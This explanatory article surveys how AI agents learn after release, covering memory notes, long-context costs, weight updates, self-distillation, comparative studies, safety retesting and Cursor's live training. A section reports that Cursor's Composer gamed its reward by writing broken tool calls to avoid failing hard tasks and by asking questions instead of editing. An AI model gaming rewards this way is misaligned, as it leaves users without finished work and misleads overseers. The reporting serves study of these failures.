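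To see which kind of failure was more common, Asawa and colleagues divided each system's gain into two parts. The first is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only older knowledge to rely on. The second is the gain on the problems after that, when it has had some feedback on the new situation. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history both got almost all their gain from the later problems, so they adapted to each situation while it lasted but carried little over to the next. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad carried over the most but adapted more slowly.

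#### Stale notes

In the database migration, a true note becomes false without anyone noticing. Prices for electronics move to a new column, but the old column stays in place. The old query still runs and returns a plausible but outdated price, so the agent gets no error message.

It's harder still when the new information never mentions the old. Suppose an assistant has saved some restaurant suggestions for a manager who lives in London, and the manager later remarks that the move to Leeds went well. When the manager asks for somewhere to have dinner, a search will return the London suggestions because they still match the request. *PACMI* (2026) points out that searching by relevance can't solve this, because a stale memory may be highly relevant. It proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that a change of address also casts doubt on the restaurant suggestions. Deleting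 the old address would be a mistake, since the assistant may need it for an expense claim from last spring.

According to *STALE* (2026), most older memory tests check whether an agent can recover a fact from a long conversation. *STALE* instead tests whether an agent notices that a later remark has made a fact obsolete. An agent could be very good at recovering facts and still recommend the London restaurants.

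*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes StateMem, a memory system built to follow such changes. StateMem clearly beat the other memory systems tested on a new benchmark of changing situations, which the same researchers built. On LongMemEval, an established test of long chat histories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 65.6% of the questions correctly with StateMem and 66.6% with the whole history in its context. These are single runs, so the two results are about equal. A good memory system can come close to full history on questions about past conversations, which is encouraging for jobs where the full history won't fit.

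#### Competition for space

An agent's notes take up space in the same context as its instructions, the customer's messages and the documents for its current task, so a memory system retrieves only a few notes at a time. If a system such as Mem0 returns ten notes and the relevant one ranks eleventh, the agent works as though it had never learned the lesson. This gets more likely as the store grows, because more notes will resemble any given request.

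Similar notes can also displace the right one or lead the agent to apply a rule to the wrong case. In the simulated bank, Mistral Large with corrections failed about a third of the tasks it had passed in the previous round. Some of those failures come from randomness in what the model and the customer say. But Tablan and colleagues accept that a rule general enough to help another model can also be misapplied to a similar-looking situation.

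Shortening the notes saves space but loses detail. Tablan and colleagues cite a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which condensing a context lost 60% of its facts and sometimes dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour without any sign of the omission.

### The memory cost of a long context

Keeping everything in the context avoids some of these problems, but the model's working record, which engineers call the KV cache, then becomes very large. The 320 kilobytes per token in Patel's example of Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, come from its 80 layers, each of which keeps 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes each:

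80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 328,000 bytes, or 320 kilobytes

A million tokens would therefore take about 320 gigabytes, although Llama 3 could not accept nearly that many. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and every user on a server can share one copy of them, but each long session needs its own record. A thousand million-token sessions would fill 320 terabytes.

Newer designs need much less memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which DeepSeek published in September 2026, describes a model whose record grows by 890 bytes per token. A million tokens take about 0.9 gigabytes, roughly 360 times less than in Patel's example. That is also 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model needed, and about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released earlier in 2026, needs.

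The savings come from several changes whose effects multiply. The model combines the entries for neighbouring tokens, so it stores fewer of them. Many of its layers reuse the entries of an earlier layer instead of keeping their own. Most of the stored numbers take up 4 bits each, compared with 16 in Llama 3. The model also keeps a detailed record of the most recent tokens, but this doesn't grow with the context.

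A long record also takes time to read. DeepSeek's model reduces this work by scoring the stored entries and reading only the highest-scoring ones. Increasing the context from about 4,000 tokens to a million adds a quarter to the computation for each new token. When a session pauses, the server can save the record to disk and reload it later. The saved copy is about an eighth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

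Compression and selective reading both risk losing a detail that matters. DeepSeek reports only slight losses from storing numbers in 4 bits, and the new model does better overall than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But those results come from standard benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model can use something it read five months earlier.

Memory use is now a much weaker objection to keeping an employee's worth of text in context. The six months of reading that would fill 6.4 terabytes at Llama 3's rate would need only about 18 gigabytes at DeepSeek's, though a thousand hours of video would still need 890 gigabytes. DeepSeek's model accepts only a million tokens at a time, so neither the reading nor the video would fit yet. *DeepSeek-V4* presents efficient long contexts as groundwork for research on online learning, not as a finished method.

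Patel doubts that model design is the main obstacle, and he mentions smaller working records as one of several ideas that already work. The poker and sales results partly support his other objection, that remembering everything is not the same as learning from it, because those agents had access to their earlier results and still drew the wrong lessons from them.

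## Learning by changing the weights after release

If an agent's lessons were in its weights instead of its notes, it would not have to search for them, and they would take up no room in the context. Labs change a model's weights for months before each release, but changing them afterwards, using only what happened on one job, is much harder.

### Forgetting

Suppose a company trains its expense agent on a month of claims and corrections. This training changes weights that also store the model's German and its knowledge of tax law, and the loss on expense claims does not measure damage to either. The model may become very good at handling claims but worse at much else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

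In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on three skills, one after another. When it was trained to imitate example answers, it improved at each skill during practice but quickly got worse at it once training moved to the next. The survey by Hou and colleagues cites evidence that this kind of training also weakens instruction following and safety training, and that among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, larger ones forgot more. Some of the loss occurs because the model stops applying its knowledge to the old task, though it still has that knowledge. Freezing the lowest layers during training largely prevents this.

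An old remedy, called replay, is to mix earlier material into the new training data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, wrote batches of facts into a model's weights in sequence. After five later batches, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first. With replay, it retained 84.8%. But in a similar sequence with a larger model, the share of each new batch that the model learned fell from 76% to 38%, so it kept old facts and got worse at absorbing new ones. (Their method limits how far each weight can move, which probably contributed.)

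Replay also requires the old data, which *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes may be unavailable. A company that downloads an open model, for instance, often can't get the data the developer trained it on. The paper also notes that penalising changes to important weights requires extra storage and computation. Many researchers therefore leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites evidence that this causes less forgetting than training all the weights. A company can also remove the adapter to restore the original model.

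### Too little data and only one try

Patel thinks the deeper problem is sample efficiency. A person can learn a lot from one working session, but he thinks a session contains too little data to improve a capable model's weights.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, give some reason to doubt this. Twenty people each worked through 20 tasks with an agent that adapted to them, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. (Ten more worked with an agent that did not adapt.) The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B, an open model with 35 billion weights. For half of the twenty, the system saved notes and written procedures after each task. For the other half, it trained an adapter to prefer the person's final version to the agent's first draft. The score is the percentage of that person's criteria that the first draft met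 before the person had helped with the task:

| Method | Abstracts | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 81.7 → 85.4 | 77.0 → 86.9 |
| Weights | 82.8 → 86.5 | 69.0 → 81.1 |

Twenty tasks were enough for an agent to learn something useful about one person through changes to its weights. The training program helped by generating extra drafts and using each as another example of what the person would not have accepted. On 30 new tasks, agents with changed weights gained 5 points on both abstracts and charts, while agents with notes gained 2 to 3. The agents with changed weights also needed 63% fewer input tokens for abstracts and 88% fewer for charts, since they had no notes to read.

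For abstracts, changing the weights captured people's taste no better than notes did, even though taste is hard to put into words. Both methods picked up 70 to 74% of what people wanted in terminology and surface form, but only 42 to 43% of what they wanted in how the problem was framed and how specific the text was. However, the scoring used written criteria that another model derived from each person's edits, so the experiment could not measure preferences that couldn't be written down.

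The participants' feedback was also unusually good, because they edited the work until they were satisfied. By contrast, a customer who stops replying to an agent may be happy or may have given up. A thumbs-up at the end of a week's work doesn't show which of a thousand actions training should reinforce.

GRPO also needs repeated attempts at the same task, which real customers rarely allow. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) uses methods that can learn from one attempt, and it stores each conversation so that training can use it many times. Reusing a conversation works only up to a point, because the model keeps changing and the recording shows what an older version did. With one of the paper's RL methods, results improved as the maximum age of a recording rose from 1 update to 25, but training became unstable at 50.

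### Self-distillation

Much of the recent work on these problems uses self-distillation, which turns what a model can do with extra context into something it can do without it. Suppose the expense agent submits a receipt without a project code, and the program returns an error message that explains the problem. Training then goes like this:

1. The model makes its attempt from its ordinary context. In this role it is the "student".
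2. The system collects some text that the student did not have. This could be the error message, a correction, a successful attempt, an expert's example or the record of a long session.
3. A copy of the same model, the "teacher", receives the task together with this text. In the version described here it doesn't write an answer. It reads the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
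4. The training program adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed during this step.
5. The system usually moves the teacher's weights a little towards the student's, then starts on another attempt.

For one position in the attempt, suppose the student can either open the project-code field or press "submit", and that each choice is a single token. With the error message in its context, the model gives these options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Without the message, it gives 0.5 to each. The reverse KL divergence measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

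KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

= 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.2) ≈ −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and a divergence of zero means that the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. Training reduces the divergence to about 0.10 when the student's probabilities reach 0.6 and 0.4, and to zero when they reach 0.8 and 0.2. The student then opens the project-code field four times out of five without being given the error message.

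"Reverse" means that the student's probabilities weight the sum. Weighting it by the teacher's probabilities instead gives the forward version, which is about 0.19 here. Shenfeld and colleagues expected the reverse version to work better but found that the forward version did.

#### Compared with one final score

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In one example, they ask a small model for a program that lists the numbers up to n. It writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its program with that feedback in its context, its probabilities drop mainly for the few tokens that set the end of the list, and training then changes those probabilities most.

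GRPO, by contrast, would penalise every token in the failed program equally. SDPO can also learn from a group in which every attempt failed, if the error messages are informative. On competitive programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 41.2%. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score.

Neither method caused much forgetting. The model's average on four other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO.

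#### Compared with imitating the transcript

A company could instead train the model to predict every token of a session's transcript, with the same loss as in pretraining. Patel thinks this is the wrong target, for the same reason he doubts very long contexts. A transcript includes the agent's failed attempts and the customer's typos, and the lesson worth keeping may be a single sentence.

Training a model to imitate examples can make it less accurate, even when the examples are good. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical examples that gave answers without the reasoning. Imitating the examples shortened the model's responses by 29% and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation from the same examples raised its accuracy to 43.7% and left its responses nearly as long as before. The teacher had seen each example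 but still reasoned in the model's usual way, so learning from it did not train the student to skip the reasoning.

A separate measurement on tool-use tasks supports this explanation. Imitation moved the model 1.26 nats away from the original, while putting an example in the original model's context moved it only 0.68 nats. A smaller change is less likely to damage the model's other abilities. The alternative to imitation took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long to train.

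#### When the teacher is wrong

The model's ability to learn from context limits how good the teacher can be. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on science questions, self-distillation did worse than imitation for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues also found that self-distillation's advantage over GRPO grew with model size.

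Even a good learner can draw the wrong lesson. The sales-forecasting agent on Continual Learning Bench overreacted to its latest result, and self-distillation would have put that overreaction into the weights. A smaller problem is that students sometimes copy phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there is no text. Patel also notes that once the student makes a serious mistake, the teacher is judging the rest of a path it would never have taken. One proposed remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onward.

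### Context, weights or both

Three studies from 2026 compare changing the weights with keeping experience in the context, and they disagree about which works better.

#### Apple and UC San Diego: context helps most

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments. The model repaired the Python library xarray, organised files and accounts through simulated apps, took measurements in a simulated laboratory, and corrected queries to a financial database. It received the tasks in each environment one at a time, and what it found out during one could help with the next.

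The agent made 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from the results and made at least one more round of attempts, which gave it further experience. The best method of using the context was simple. It kept one successful attempt per task, in full, and stopped adding more when about 76,000 tokens were full. These are the success rates, averaged over five random orders of the tasks:

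| Method | Python library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

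Context alone added 20.6 points to the average, and GRPO added another 2.2. The second gain could be partly luck, since the standard errors are 1.0 and 1.3 points and the agent did worse on the apps. But GRPO also raised the average with each of the three other ways of choosing what to keep. Its largest gain, 6.3 points, came with a method that also kept failed attempts.

Records of the agent's actions show that, with earlier attempts in its context, it stopped looking up things it already knew, such as how to call an app. It also stopped checking things specific to the new task. On the database, it increasingly submitted a correction without running any queries first.

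In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt, the agent with context alone found the bill and the three roommates, requested $31.25 from each, and submitted. That amount would have been right for a $125 bill. In the matching attempt, the agent with both context and GRPO divided 119 by 4, requested $29.75 from each roommate, and read the requests back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 of its attempts, while the agent with context alone succeeded in 10 of 16.

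GRPO partly restored such checks in all four environments, while the agent kept skipping the lookups it no longer needed. This makes sense because GRPO rewards whatever works on the current task, and an agent that copies an old shortcut will sometimes fail. The study does not prove that the restored checks caused the higher scores. Testing that would require forcing agents to make the checks or preventing them from doing so.

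SDPO restored the checks less consistently than GRPO. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that SDPO's teacher, which also works from extra context, may take the same shortcuts and pass them on. Unequal training may also explain the difference, since GRPO made eight updates per task from 32 attempts and SDPO made three from 48.

#### Berkeley: it depends on what changes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a July 2026 study led from UC Berkeley, tried eight methods on Qwen3-8B in situations where the world changed in different ways. It tested a smaller selection in a fourth setting, a copy of Gmail:

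| What changed | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from tool use to finance to biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, gained a lot in finance and lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Facts on Wikipedia, over three monthly steps | GRPO learned some new facts without losing old ones | Self-distillation halved its score on facts that had not changed |
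| Financial markets, from 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation predicted later years with about 62% accuracy | GRPO got worse at predicting past and future years |
| A mailbox, through the agent's own actions | Saved advice and imitation of a stronger model both helped | Success still fell as the chain of tasks got longer |

In the markets test, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. The feedback was noisy because shares rise for many reasons that are not in the report, so GRPO often rewarded a bad argument that happened to end in the right answer. GRPO did well on Wikipedia facts, where the reward was much more reliable.

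The failure of self-distillation on changed facts is harder to interpret, because the method has worked for new facts. When Shenfeld and colleagues used it to teach a model about natural disasters from 2025, the model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct. Replacing an old fact may be harder than adding one. The Berkeley researchers also changed the method by using the model from the previous stage as the teacher. This pulls the student back towards its earlier answers, which helps prevent forgetting but makes outdated facts harder to correct.

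The two studies also use the name "SDPO" for what appear to be different methods. Mirtaheri and colleagues used Hübotter and colleagues' method, with a reverse KL divergence and a teacher that sees a successful attempt or the feedback. The Berkeley paper cites the same source but describes SDPO as "sequential DPO". DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, and in the Berkeley version the model from the previous stage writes both answers. The two papers' SDPO results therefore shouldn't count as two tests of one method.

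#### CLaaS: weights do much better

Fallah and colleagues, writing in June, got nearly the opposite of the Apple result. Their agent, also based on Qwen3-8B, had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the agent improved. The agent met 100 situations, with one conversation in each, and afterwards they tested it on all of them:

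| Method | Rules kept at the end | Rules kept in situations not yet met |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier conversations in context | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| PPO, an older form of RL | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% |

The second column is the average over tests run during training, each on situations that training had not yet reached. It shows that the changed weights did more than store answers to old attacks. SDPO also forgot roughly half as much as the agent that used its context.

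#### Why they disagree

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. In the Apple study, much of what an agent needed was information, such as where a piece of code is or how an app works, which a transcript of an earlier success contains. In CLaaS, the agent already had the rules in its instructions but needed to follow them more reliably under pressure. Old conversations with an attacker who has since changed tactics don't help much, and they put more text between the agent and its instructions. Training can strengthen the agent's tendency to follow the rules.

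The feedback also differed. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave GRPO 32 attempts at each task in fresh copies of the environment, with a grader for each. This amounts to a training environment, which few customers could provide. CLaaS is closer to deployment because it learns from a single conversation, though it also automatically checked whether the agent followed the rules. Its version of SDPO could use a conversation for up to 50 updates, which may help explain why SDPO ranked first there but did worse than no learning in the Apple study.

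Model size explains little, since the three main models all had 8 or 9 billion weights. But Qwen3.5-9B is newer than Qwen3-8B and may be better at using a long history. The length of the experience may also matter. In the Apple study, GRPO alone compared best with context alone on the database, where it did slightly better. The database had twice as many tasks as any other environment in that study.

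### What small models can't show

The largest model trained in these experiments has 35 billion weights, and most have fewer than 10 billion, while DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. The results may not hold at that size. A larger model is likely to learn more from its context, which may leave less for new weights to add. It is also likely to be a better teacher, so self-distillation should teach it more. Experiments on small models don't show which effect would be stronger in a much larger one.

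It's also unclear how forgetting changes in larger models, because the evidence that it gets worse with size stops at 7 billion weights and comes from ordinary fine-tuning. A frontier model might also skip fewer checks than Qwen3.5-9B, which would leave GRPO less to correct. Outside researchers can't settle these questions for models such as Claude or GPT because they can't freely train the weights, and the labs have published little about their own attempts.

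The experiments are also short. Twenty tasks with one person, or 44 on one database, are enough to show that learning has started, but not whether a model is still improving after six months of updates or whether small losses have added up.

### Testing the changed model

Even if an update works perfectly, it produces a model that nobody has tested. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that the main drawback of learning after release is "loss of certification", more than the computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews and customers' own tests, all of which refer to one set of weights. A company that retrained its model every night would produce 365 new sets a year, or 365,000 if it did this separately for 1,000 customers.

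The most worrying problem is that once the weights change, the model in use is no longer the one that was tested for safety before release. Oxford AIGI's January 2026 post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other abilities. If training on customers' work can damage a model's German, it can also damage its refusal to write malware.

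Testing everything again after an update is often impractical. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites the computation required, delays and missing data, and proposes calculating in advance a region of weights within which the model is guaranteed to maintain a given level of performance. If an update would move the weights outside this region, the method pulls them back to it. The guarantee covers only the kinds of performance that were specified.

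*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after an update, evaluators need to recheck only the parts of an evaluation whose assumptions the update affects. That could save a lot of work after a change to a search index. It helps less after a change to the weights, because it is hard to tell which parts are affected. The paper recommends more retesting when a change is opaque.

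A cheaper first step is to look for differences. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each new version on a fixed set of old requests and on a fresh set, and measuring how often the type of outcome changes:

D = probability that the old and new versions respond differently to the same request

The model might answer a request, refuse it or pass it to a person. If the new version gives a different type of response to 30 out of 1,000 requests, D is 3%, and a reviewer can look at those 30. Some of the changes may be improvements. D does not count cases where both versions answer a tax question but only the new one gets it wrong, so the company also has to check whether answers are correct.

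Safety tools attached to the model also need testing. Some companies use a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works and raises an alarm if a request looks harmful. An update changes those numbers. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), the company can reset the alarm's threshold by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model, without labelling any new data. This restores the old rate of false alarms, but not necessarily the share of harmful requests the probe catches.

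Liu, Lu and colleagues try to make updates reversible. Companies often store each weight in only 4 bits, so each stored value represents a small range of possible values. Their method moves weights only within these ranges, so rounding the changed weights gives back exactly the file that the company released. Deleting the update restores the original model. They note that the updated model still behaves differently, so the old test results do not apply to it, but the company has a tested version to go back to.

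Changes to an agent's memory, tools or working procedures can alter its behaviour, just as new weights can, so *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends safety checks after these changes too.

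## What released products learn from their users

Very few released products change their weights because of what people do with them. The clearest examples are two coding models from Cursor, a company whose editor programmers use to write software. The big general-purpose chatbots save notes about each user and keep the same weights until the next version. These are the main cases (Cursor published its timings in September 2025 and March 2026):

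| Product | What changes with use | Who benefits | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types | Weights | All users | About two hours |
| Cursor Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks | Weights | All users | As little as five hours |
| Memory in Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Muse | Saved text | Usually one user | During or soon after a chat |
| Claude, when Anthropic trains on consumer chats | Weights of later versions | All users | Months |
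| Gemini, tuned through Google's Vertex AI | An adapter | One customer | When the customer runs the training |

### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab makes a prediction whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If it shows the prediction, the programmer either accepts it by pressing the Tab key or keeps typing, so feedback arrives almost at once. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reported that the model was handling over 400 million requests a day.

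Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next, so it's better to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, seems to have dealt with this in 2022 by adding a second, much simpler model. It scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead decided to train Tab itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

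Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model therefore scores best if it shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of +0.5 for an accepted suggestion and −0.5 for a rejected one would raise the threshold to 50%.

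Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code and suggest more there. With the simpler reward, a model could score well by suggesting only short, obvious things like closing brackets, which is presumably one reason Cursor doesn't use it.

As in a training environment, the training program makes each suggestion more or less probable in proportion to its reward. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, but a programmer sees only one suggestion at a time, so Tab's training has no group to compare. It can work without one because much of the luck in individual rewards averages out over hundreds of millions of requests.

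The calculation also assumes that the current version of the model made the suggestions. Once an update changes the weights, the old records show how people reacted to a different model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and collect fresh reactions before it can update the model again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, programmers would have rejected 70 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and programmers would reject about 49. Almost all of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which is useful but a very small part of what a new programmer learns on the job.

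### Cursor Composer

Composer does something closer to a whole job. It reads files, runs commands and edits a program over many steps. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor retrains it on live use. One round goes like this:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
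3. The training program uses those rewards to adjust the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its coding tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

The whole round takes about five hours. The fourth step is a practical way to retest a model after every update, at least for a coding model with automatic tests. Repeating a full safety review of a general chatbot several times a day would be much harder.

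Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. Code from the retrained version stayed in people's projects 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Both changes are small. If users had complained about one edit in ten, a 3.13% reduction would prevent about three complaints per thousand edits. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds of retraining produced these gains. With several rounds a day, the gains could add up quickly, or they could level off after a week.

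Feedback on Composer takes longer to arrive than feedback on Tab. Composer users typically react within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects agents to work for longer in the background, with people checking on them only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think feedback on these longer tasks will be clearer, because users will be judging finished work, but that there will be less of it. For example, an agent that worked alone for a week would get feedback from each user only once a week.

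#### Reward hacking with real users

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to write broken calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because it never received a negative reward for them.

For illustration, suppose a success scored +1 and a failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average, while a broken call would score 0. Giving a 0 for showing nothing sensibly discourages bad suggestions in Tab's training, but giving a 0 for a broken call let Composer avoid hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

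Composer also started asking questions when it should have been editing. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking what the user wants is often appropriate, which made this harder to recognise as cheating. The reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and its rate of edits would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

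Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. But their annoyance makes cheating harder to get away with only if it lowers the reward. With the broken tool calls, Cursor was discarding the examples in which users had reason to be annoyed. With the questions, the company discovered the problem through its own monitoring. Live training gives engineers better opportunities to discover cheating, but they still have to look for it, and customers are using the product in the meantime.

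#### Live training comes last

Cursor uses live training to improve a model that is already good. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explained that people won't use a bad model, so it won't get any feedback to learn from. Live training is also currently inefficient, because many of the computers sit idle while Cursor waits for users to react to the latest checkpoint. In a simulation, the model can attempt a task 16 or 128 times, and a strange result only wastes some computing time, whereas in live training it reaches a customer.

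Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided much of the infrastructure, called live training the "cherry on top". Cassano hopes it will play a larger part. But so far, live training hasn't led Cursor to cut back on simulated practice. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Composer 2.5 is also a commercial example of self-distillation. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that when the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools. Cursor then trained the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gave with the hint. The model has about a trillion weights, far more than the models in the laboratory comparisons. However, Cursor did this before release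 and changed several other things at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much the hints contributed.

### One model for every user

Tab and Composer learn from all their users together, and no user gets a personal version. If a programmer in Leeds rejects a suggestion, the rejection slightly changes the model that someone in Osaka uses a few hours later.

This works well for things that most programmers want, such as code that runs. Where people disagree, the model can learn to follow clues in the context, such as the naming style of the surrounding files, so that it suits two companies with opposite styles. But it can't learn from other people's work that one company never changes its payment system on a Friday. To follow that rule, the model needs somebody to have written it down where the model can read it.

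Jackson and colleagues wrote in March that Cursor was exploring models for particular organisations or types of work. Cursor doesn't appear to have launched any since. Its next big project was another shared model, trained from scratch and intended to work beyond coding, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. It's unclear whether Cursor also retrains that model on live use.

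One difficulty is that a single customer produces little data. A customer that accounts for a thousandth of Cursor's traffic would need about 5,000 hours, or seven months, to generate as many tokens as Cursor collects in a five-hour round. The customer might need fewer tokens, since its model would start from the shared one and have less to learn. In the experiment with abstracts and charts, 20 tasks were enough for one person, though the feedback was much better than customers usually give.

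### What chatbots remember

General-purpose chatbots store what they learn about a user as text. Claude's earlier memory feature added details from each chat, such as the user's role and preferred style, to a running summary, according to Syracuse University's guidance for staff and students. A newer version keeps separate entries and updates them during the chat, according to mythos.one.

Claude's newer memory may therefore save a misunderstanding before the user has corrected it, whereas the agent in the simulated bank had to wait for feedback. The risk is smaller for a fact about the user, such as a job title, than for a rule about how to do a task. Users can also change what Claude has stored.

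Memory became much more widely available during 2026. Anthropic extended it to free users in March, when ChatGPT's free plan already included it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Anthropic now also turns memory on by default for individual subscribers. In businesses, the account's owner decides whether employees can use it. It is on by default for employees in most organisations that joined on or after October 31, 2026, while employees in older ones have to turn it on themselves.

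Claude's memory from chats is also available in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager, and that memory already includes who the manager is and how they like updates written. Each project has its own memory, so details of one client's work don't turn up in another's.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists information that Claude won't store even if a user allows it to remember sensitive topics, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. This is sensible for privacy, but an assistant in an immigration lawyer's office would have to get some of its background from case files each time.

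Meta makes similar claims for Muse Wonder, a model it released in October. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said it can carry information across "days, weeks, months" so that people don't have to explain themselves again (Griffin, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, 2026). He was describing a model that remembers its users, which doesn't imply that its weights change.

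Because these memories are text, users can move them between products. Anthropic lets new users import their history from ChatGPT by copying and pasting, and VentureBeat reports that business users can download Claude's memories of a project and move them to ChatGPT or Gemini. Users couldn't transfer a change to Claude's weights this way, because it wouldn't work in a different model.

All of this meets the broad definition of learning on the job, but Anthropic could turn on memory for a hundred million people without making Claude any better at difficult work.

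### Training later versions on conversations

What a user tells Claude can also affect the weights of a future version. Individual users can choose whether Anthropic trains on their chats. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. It uses automated tools to filter out or disguise sensitive information and leaves deleted conversations out of future training.

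This is much slower than Cursor's method. If a user corrected Claude's understanding of a tax form in July 2026, the correction probably had no effect on November's Claude Fable 5.2, whose training data ended in June. It might affect a later version, but it would be one conversation among a huge number, and every user would get any improvement that resulted.

The rules for businesses are stricter. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats or coding sessions unless they join its Development Partner Program or otherwise opt in. Employees could easily miss one exception, which is that Anthropic may train on material they report by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI also keeps business customers' data out of training, according to aggregoctt's *Anthropic users face a new choice*.

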